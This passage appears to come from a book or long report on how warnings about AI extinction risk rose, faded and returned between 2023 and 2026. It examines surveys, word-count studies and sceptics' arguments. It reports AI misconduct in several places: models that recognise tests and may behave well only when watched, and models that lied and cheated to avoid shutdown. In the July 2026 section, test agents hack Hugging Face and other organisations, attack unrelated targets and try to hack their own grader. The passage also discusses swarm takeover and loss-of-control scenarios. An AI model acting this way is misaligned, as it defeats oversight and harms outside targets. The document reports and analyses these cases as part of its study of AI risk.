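In September 2025, the month the book came out, Ressa announced a *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, ten Nobel laureates and a few employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with real enforcement. The organisers' examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission. In July 2026, Ressa's UN panel reported that it had found "no unified deployed mechanism for risk management" across countries.

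In October the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports it. The preamble lists concerns ranging from people's economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction".

The signatories were unusually varied. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

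All three had signed the extinction statement of May 2023, which committed them to nothing. The 2025 statement mentions the same danger, but the ban it supports would have stopped work that their companies were racing to do. They may still have believed in the danger and had other reasons for not signing. Amodei, for one, thought a halt was unworkable. Hinton, by contrast, did not sign the pause letter in 2023 but supported a ban with no fixed end two and a half years later.

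A ban on superintelligence would be difficult because a government would have to decide which systems count as steps towards it, and a company could continue almost any project by calling it something else. Supporters can answer that a treaty would define its terms, as arms treaties do, and that the first task was to show public support for a ban.

### The sceptics' arguments

The warnings met three different objections. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence because they learn from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can give machines other objectives, with built-in guardrails.

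Even if LeCun is right about language models, that may not be reassuring for long, because he is trying to develop the kind of system that would replace them. His point about dominance answers a crude version of the fear. In the mathematical studies, power is only a means to whatever goal an agent has, not something the agent enjoys. LeCun is right if engineers can reliably choose the goal and the guardrails, but the UN panel found that ensuring agents behave as intended was still an unsolved problem.

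Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers a more developed alternative. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, and to take decades to have its full effect. They separate three things that people often confuse: inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies have to satisfy regulators and retrain staff. They also think that an AI can do great harm only if people give it power, and that a system which misread its instructions badly enough to destroy humanity would fail at much smaller tasks first, so nobody would trust it with large ones.

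Some of the UN panel's own evidence supports them. Its members also distinguish access to AI from its adoption, and note that factories had electricity for decades before they became clearly more productive. Danish data showed almost no effect of AI on employment or wages. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

The argument that AI must first earn people's trust assumes that good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones, a weakness that became clearer after the essay appeared. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only while someone is checking. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, and so far researchers have mostly found it in artificial situations. They recommend making society more resilient, for example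 by improving its defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, which would be useful whoever is right.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) was the harshest critique. El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, dated the paper 30 November and had submitted it for review by the time it began to circulate in December. It criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. El Louadi traced both works to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which would design a better one still.

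El Louadi searched the record of 2023 to 2025 for three things he thought this chain required: AI that keeps improving itself without human help, AI that is aware of its situation and plans accordingly, and deadly misalignment that nobody can correct. He found none. He wrote that human researchers had devised every major advance in how models are built, and that experiments in self-improvement levelled off after one or two rounds.

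He followed Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff in concluding that talk of extinction distracted people from the power of a few companies. He feared that it drew money and attention away from job losses and bias, and let those companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety. Those would be serious harms, but they would not make the danger of extinction less real, and a government can address both problems by breaking up a monopoly and testing its products.

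### What 2026 did to El Louadi's evidence

| El Louadi's claim, November 2025 | Evidence by July 2026, as the UN panel reported it | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress shows no acceleration | A combined index of about 40 tests rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 afterwards | No |
| Each year's gains are shrinking | The best score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | No |
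| Revenues lag behind investment | Leading AI companies' annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to over $70 billion; the largest cloud companies' capital spending is heading for $770 billion in 2026 | Only partly |
| AI shows no awareness of its situation | Models may recognise tests, and some have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down | Not as he stated it |
| AI does not keep improving itself without human help | AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code; the panel puts self-improving agents in the long term | Yes, by mid-2026 |

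The first claim was already doubtful when El Louadi made it. The index, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, changed pace during the years he examined. METR, a research group that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, found a similar change. That length had been doubling every 6.6 months, and after October 2024 it doubled every 4.6 months.

El Louadi missed this partly because of how he drew his main graph. He calculated the line he labels as observed progress from the growth in computing power used for training, not from test results. His formula converts more computing power into smooth improvement, so the line could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if there had been one.

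His evidence for shrinking gains has a different flaw. He compared rising research spending with yearly improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were approaching full marks, so they had few points left to gain. The United Nations panel warned that such tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

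Faster progress is not the intelligence explosion that Good imagined. Companies were spending far more on computing power and had found better ways to train models to reason, so human effort can explain much of the acceleration. AI now contributes to that effort. On one set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human experts on work of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration, so his verdict that the issue was "unambiguous" is too strong.

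He also wrote that catastrophic alignment failures had fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but cited no measurement. The reports by Bengio's team and the UN panel contain plenty of evidence that developers have improved some safeguards, but none that supports a decline that large.

His remaining argument is that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people doubt that one is near. For most of that time, no computer could write a useful program, let alone help to design its successor, so those decades are weak evidence of what will happen once computers can. The absence of a deadly AI so far is also weak evidence, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone, and there could be no earlier example. That makes their prediction very hard to test in advance, which is why El Louadi calls it speculation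 and why Bengio's team keeps looking for smaller warning signs, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched.

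## Word counts and opinion surveys

The evidence for a retreat so far comes mostly from single statements that stood out, such as an answer to a senator, a summit declaration and a chief executive's essay. Several researchers have instead measured language across many documents, which should reduce the danger of seeing a trend that isn't there. Their counts neither confirm nor refute the retreat. Companies used the words "safety" and "risk" far more often in 2024 than in 2022, but these words usually refer to something other than extinction. Surveys of AI researchers are more useful because they include direct questions about extinction, and the answers suggest that concern rose slightly between 2023 and 2024.

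### "Safety" in OpenAI's publications

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 of its papers and reports, published between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", and counted each group's uses by year. In the web articles, the "safe" group rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. They call this a fivefold spike but don't give the starting point. The count was six times its 2022 level in 2023 and nearly eleven times that level in 2024.

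These are raw totals, and Wilfley and colleagues do not adjust for the number of articles published. A company that publishes three times as many articles will use most words about three times as often. OpenAI itself tagged 2 news articles "Safety" in 2022, 13 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 11 in the first half of 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, uses of the word rose by almost 80% while the number of articles with that tag fell.

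The larger problem is that the count does not distinguish between different uses of "safety". An article about protecting children adds to the total just as one about superintelligence does. In 2019, many of the uses concerned Safety Gym, a set of practice environments for training AI. By 2025, typical phrases were "safety check" and "safety testing".

Wilfley and colleagues found an example of this problem in the word "policy". OpenAI used it 143 times in its 2017 web articles, more than in any later year. The count was high because of the word's technical meaning, not because of an early interest in government. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. The researchers noticed the change in meaning only because they also looked at the neighbouring words.

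The count for "alignment" also moved in the wrong direction, even though misalignment is one of the two dangers people usually mean by extinction risk. It fell from 57 in 2022 to 37 in 2023, the year OpenAI wrote most bluntly about existential risk.

### "Risk" in company reports

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, studied 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed on British stock exchanges. They searched for passages about AI and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort them by type. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

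| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", "safety" and "safely" on OpenAI's website | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 (to July) |
| "Risk" on OpenAI's website | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 (to July) |
| "Alignment" on OpenAI's website | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 (to July) |
| British annual reports that mention AI as a risk | 4.8% | 9.8% | 30.4% | 41.2% |

The share of British companies' annual reports that mention AI risk tripled in 2024, the year Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. The increase does not mean that company directors became more alarmed about extinction as the head of OpenAI became more optimistic, because mentions of risk do not measure that alarm.

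British law requires these companies to describe the main risks to their own business, and a board can do little to protect its shareholders from human extinction. Jaworski and Sutton sorted the risks into ten categories. The most common in 2025 was losing out to competitors, followed by cyberattacks and technical failures. National security came last, and no category covered extinction or loss of control.

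A fixed list of categories can miss topics its makers left out, so Jaworski and Sutton also had a model label a sample of 100 passages without the list. It labelled 96, and every label fitted one of the ten categories. This suggests that companies seldom mention extinction in these reports, though the sample is small.

Most of what the companies write about AI is very general. Jaworski and Sutton give the example "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business", which could appear in almost any report. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described a specific danger and what the company was doing about it.

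The method's main weakness is that only one person labelled the 474 passages used to check the model. The model flagged 97% of the passages that this person considered to be about risk, and the person agreed with 82% of the model's flags, so the overall rise is probably real. The model's choices among the ten categories matched the person's much less well, so the ranking of the categories is less certain.

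### Essays by executives

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, searched the writing of people who run and fund the industry for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He chose two texts each by Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Suleyman and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, written between 2017 and 2025. He marked sentences that expressed or contradicted this trust, weighted them by type, and calculated the difference between the two totals per thousand words.

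Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. Pichai went from slightly sceptical in 2020 to strongly enthusiastic in 2025, when he wrote about the Paris summit. Suleyman's was the only score that fell after the launch of ChatGPT.

This fits the idea that industry leaders turned towards opportunity, but two texts per person are too few to establish a trend. Both of Altman's date from 2024, so they cannot show how he changed after 2023. One of Amodei's is a set of remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, and the other is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about benefits that would naturally sound more hopeful. Hassabis and Musk are missing because they had published nothing that met the rules for inclusion. Pérez-Urbina warns that the differences may reflect the audience and occasion more than a change of conviction.

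His scoring also makes extinction warnings hard to detect. A sentence that acknowledges a risk counts one point against faith in technology, while one that proposes a technical solution counts two points in favour. Someone who wrote that AI might kill everyone and then asked for research on how to control it would score as an enthusiast. Bengio, who founded LawZero to do such research, might be scored the same way.

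Pérez-Urbina notes that 18 of the 19 executives and investors he identified did not sign the pause letter, and he takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the prevailing concern for safety in early 2023. But at least four of the 18 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's Kevin Scott) signed the extinction statement two months later, so declining to call for a pause does not show that they doubted the danger.

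### American news coverage

In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American news outlets using software that counts words from fixed lists. One list measured whether an article sounded positive or negative overall, and the others measured whether its language about the future was hopeful or fearful.

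The overall tone became slightly more negative, by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while talk of the future became slightly more hopeful, by 0.026. Paluch had expected both scores to rise. Over seven years, each change adds up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, which few readers would notice. Tone declined at about the same rate in left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, but hopefulness grew mainly in the centrist ones.

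The two results are compatible because a reporter can write critically about lawsuits and job losses today and still describe AI as a source of future growth. The shift in talk about the future resembles the opportunity framing that politicians adopted, but Paluch fitted one straight line to the whole period, which would hide any surge in fear of AI in 2023 that faded in 2024. He looked for sudden changes only in the month before and after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, not around the pause letter or the extinction statement.

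He also included only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". By 2024 many journalists were writing about "ChatGPT" or "generative AI" instead, and he acknowledges that his search may have missed some of this coverage. Counting listed words also doesn't show whether a threat is to a newspaper's revenue or to the human species.

### Counting "extinction" itself

None of these four studies tracks extinction warnings specifically. Roll Call's search of the Senate's AI road map and the comparison of the summit declarations come closest to a direct count, but both are much smaller in scale. In the declarations, "catastrophic" appears once in six texts.

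A larger count would need the same kind of document from each year and an adjustment for length. Someone would also have to read each passage, because rising use of the word might only mean that more people were arguing against the idea. A search would find Altman's 2023 remark that he did not expect everyone to go extinct, as well as most of El Louadi's attack on the idea.

### Scoring Congress

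The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to assess every member of Congress, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Claude searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. GPT-4o then scored those statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. The blogger concluded that "roughly 20" members took AGI seriously and named 21 who did.

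That figure includes members who may not fear extinction. According to the blogger's notes, seven of the 21 were not clearly worried about safety, and most of these were thinking mainly of a race with China. Representative Nancy Mace, for example, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The other 14 showed at least some concern about safety, though the blogger was unsure about several of them. They include Senators Bernie Sanders, Blumenthal and Hawley, as well as Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement and said that AI could "destroy the world, literally".

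The scores are noisy, partly because GPT-4o may split its probability between two very different scores for the same person, such as 30 and 90. The blogger's program averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities, so a member could end up with 60 even if none of their statements expressed moderate concern. A blank result may mean that a member had said nothing, or only that Claude had failed to find their statements. The blogger checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but regarded the scores as rough.

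The members most concerned about existential risk were mostly Democrats, although the blogger admitted that this graph "looks mostly like noise". A reader who worked in politics added that members' statements on an issue can differ from their votes. The exercise covers only one moment, so it cannot show whether Congress had become more or less worried since 2023.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The last two surveys are the best available test of whether experts became less worried while politicians and executives changed their tone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of these, a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. It took place in October 2023 and repeated almost all its questions from 2016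 and 2022 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered the results in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Both surveys asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the definition of existential risk, so a person who expects humanity to survive under the permanent rule of machines should also give a high probability.

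| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The 10% median comes from press accounts. The Czech SMARTmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and rounds the mean to 18%.

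The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%, so the median moves from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them answer 10% or above. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Portfolio put the share at 51% in 2024. A fairly small shift in opinion could therefore have doubled the median.

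The wording of the question also matters. The survey has three versions of the extinction question, one of which asks about the next hundred years, and each researcher gets one at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* states that the 2023 median was either 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Comparing a 5% answer to one version with a 10% answer to another would suggest that concern had doubled even if nobody had changed their mind. Portfolio correctly compares answers to the general question only with each other.

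Only about one in ten of the people invited in 2024 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Who takes part can greatly affect the results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the question. Their median answer before the event began was around 50%, ten times that of the researchers in 2023. The AI Impacts surveys invite researchers because of what they have published, which reduces self-selection but does not remove it. Staff at the leading laboratories are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less.

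The survey's results appeared in September 2026, amid a new wave of warnings, but the researchers had answered 21 months earlier, so their answers cannot show how experts reacted to the events of 2026. They do cover the first year of the retreat. Between October 2023 and December 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it, and France dropped "safety" from the name of the summit it was planning. Over the same months, the researchers' estimates of the danger did not fall, and they came to expect very capable machines five years sooner.

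Despite their estimates, most respondents did not want AI development to slow down. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. For the next 30 years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

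Only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in another survey named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This does not contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still be more concerned about something else.

The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The result cannot extend the AI Impacts trend to 2026, because the sample is small and respondents rated plausibility rather than giving a probability.

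### A 10% from the machines

A second figure of 10% comes from AI models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question, and the median answer was exactly 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023.

The models probably learned this answer from people. Surveys, forecasters or experts came up in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the models reflect an average of what humans have published, adjusted by further training. Newer models gave more similar estimates, but not higher ones. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds may therefore get a confident consensus answer, even though experts have never agreed on one.

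### The public

Many Americans still feared AI in late 2025, despite that year's optimistic talk. In an October YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI. The poll took place almost a year before the warnings from inside the laboratories.

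A single poll cannot show whether the public has become more or less afraid since 2023. That would take at least two polls with identical questions and similar samples. The poll's results also cannot be compared with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher who puts the risk at 10% would probably tell a pollster that it was unlikely.

The poll also suggests that fear has little effect on what people do. Of those who had used a chatbot, 85% found it at least somewhat helpful. Businesses have little reason to expect customers who fear AI to stop using it, and politicians may reasonably wonder how many of these people would change their vote because of that fear.

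## The return of extinction warnings, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. The heads of all three companies, who had not signed the pause letter in 2023, now supported slower development. President Trump rejected a slowdown, but six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with him at the end of September.

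### The July incidents and the employees' letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Days later Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to The New Indian Express. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Still, the incidents involved real targets, whereas researchers had previously seen such behaviour mostly in artificial situations.

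On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that leads to the next generation of AI. In the opening, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

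The employees wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request was milder than the pause letter's demand for an immediate halt, but it came from people who would have to carry out any slowdown themselves. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Amodei had called the idea of slowing AI substantially "fundamentally untenable" in January, but six months later he wanted governments to make it possible.

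*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories. Nearly a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, perhaps because they feared trouble at work. The next day thezvi counted 1,224 signatories, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons on X. He had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only about four months at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. His post passed 150 million views.

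Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and did not resign, supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios reported that he also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger's figure is close to the median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, but it is considerably more alarming because it covers only extinction within ten years.

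Coxon had said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or within about four years. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* combines Coxon's statement with Hubinger's, reporting that Anthropic's researchers see a more than 10% chance of extinction "this decade". The article itself reports Hubinger's time frame correctly, but a reader who saw only the summary would think he expected the danger much sooner than he had said.

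Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He did not say by when. Julie Steele, who works on OpenAI's safety team, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Hinton, whose public estimate had been 10 to 20%, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not unreasonable".

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of its non-profit foundation that week, was more specific about how things might go wrong. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If developers built a superintelligence without better alignment, Christiano expected people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most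 people could die". That outcome would be an existential disaster even if some people survived, but it is not quite the extinction in the headline.

Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders heard a safety alarm. The article compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair in that few people would accept such odds from an aircraft maker. But Boeing could base its figure on records of past flights, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

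### Had the companies been hiding their fears?

Coxon also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were playing down how powerful what they were building could be. If the companies' leaders were privately more alarmed than they sounded, they may have softened their warnings and made them less prominent in 2024 and 2025 without changing their beliefs.

Other researchers' statements give the idea some support. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In video statements described in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, current and former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers said that their fears were sincere and not marketing. They also said that the laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, which could help explain why a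 company with worried staff might still make cheerful announcements. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that many of his old colleagues had privately shared their concerns with him since the Hugging Face attack.

Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares to speak. He left two months before they would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain if the company's value rose.

But the Los Angeles Times reports that his complaint was about how powerful the systems would be. Altman had not hidden that from the Senate in 2025, though he left out how dangerous they might be. A person could also sincerely believe that AGI was near and that the risk had become manageable, which is roughly what Altman said in public.

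The claim doesn't fit Amodei well. He had published a long essay in January 2026 that discussed the extermination of humanity, and Axios notes in *Behind the Curtain* that he and others had been giving it similar warnings for years. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". Amodei may still have softened some of his interviews, as he did in 2024 when he declined to give a p(doom), but overall he has not concealed his concerns.

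Researchers' beliefs also differ from those of chief executives. Of these statements, only Marks's remark about seniority concerns people near the top of a company, and it is one employee's impression. People who are worried are also more likely to record a video about it. In a round-up at the end of November, thezvi listed "some lab employees" among those less worried about AI killing everyone.

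These accounts are good evidence that many researchers took extinction more seriously in 2026 than their companies' announcements suggested. They reveal little about what Altman believed. He said in November 2023 that he did not expect humanity to go extinct, and nobody has shown that he privately thought otherwise. Estimates he wrote down in 2023 and 2025 would be much better evidence than the recollections of people who worked for him.

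### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them.

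He admitted that the attack had hurt no one and cost little, but he worried that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet by turning ordinary computers into a permanent network under its control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to grow from there.

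His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, all the time. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts coordination between competitors.
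3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

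He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive people. Studying their alignment problems, he said, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This reasoning is sensible for laboratory research, but the signatories of the pause letter had also wanted companies to write shared safety protocols and governments to set up regulators. Neither task required a model that could deceive people, and a government that had begun this work in 2023 would have been better prepared in 2026.

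Amodei now considered a slowdown necessary, not merely possible, a large change from his position in January, but he kept some of his conditions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

### How the other executives responded

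Within hours, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. He said development should not stop, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and he wanted companies to start coordinating without waiting for legislation.

OpenAI had also returned to supporting compulsory rules. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Five months earlier, Lehane had urged the industry to explain why AI would be good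 for people.

OpenAI had moved back towards Altman's 2023 position on regulation, at least in its public requests. In his replies to Amodei, Altman did not say how likely he now considered extinction, so his posts are better evidence of his position on policy than of his beliefs about the risk.

Musk wrote that Amodei was right and pointed out that he had long been sounding the alarm himself. He later added that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker idea than Amodei's. Keeping a model from customers reduces misuse, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and one of the models behind them was not yet on sale.

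Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Zuckerberg responded at the end of the month with a post about the White House accord. He called the companies' promises of internal controls and audits a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. He did not mention extinction or a slower pace, which is consistent with his long-standing doubts about the danger.

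Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters, "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down." He thought the laboratories exaggerated the need for coordination and "could just stop unilaterally". Anthropic had answered this argument in February, when it rewrote its promise to pause, arguing that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones set the pace. Kokotajlo criticized that reasoning, saying that senior people at the laboratories had "convinced themselves that they are the good guys".

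The companies' conduct in September gives some support to each side. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models that month as they competed for customers. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models and held back the release of a more powerful one.

### The people who rejected the warnings

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction to Coxon a "doom loop" at a defence industry conference. He said the post put all the built-up fears into "one well-written tweet", and thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could limit the harm. His department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on the military use of its models, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. He was therefore not a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff, but many administration officials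 shared his faith in markets.

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. This is a reasonable objection to Hubinger's 10% estimate of extinction, because Hubinger did not describe such a scenario either. It is a weaker objection to Christiano, who worried mainly about losing control.

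Optimists described in the Los Angeles Times made the more practical argument that even a very strong AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world, so governments could easily stop the most dangerous attempts. The same article reports that companies had begun to let agents contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, and that AI had helped scientists design new viruses. An AI that can order goods and hire help still depends on people, but they might not know what they are helping it do.

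The optimists also pointed to earlier doomsday predictions, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, which did not come true because people noticed the problem and fixed it. Those cases give reason to expect success with AI only if companies and governments also do the work.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside existing dangers. She noted that armies were using AI systems to kill people. She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, war or the environmental effects of data centres.

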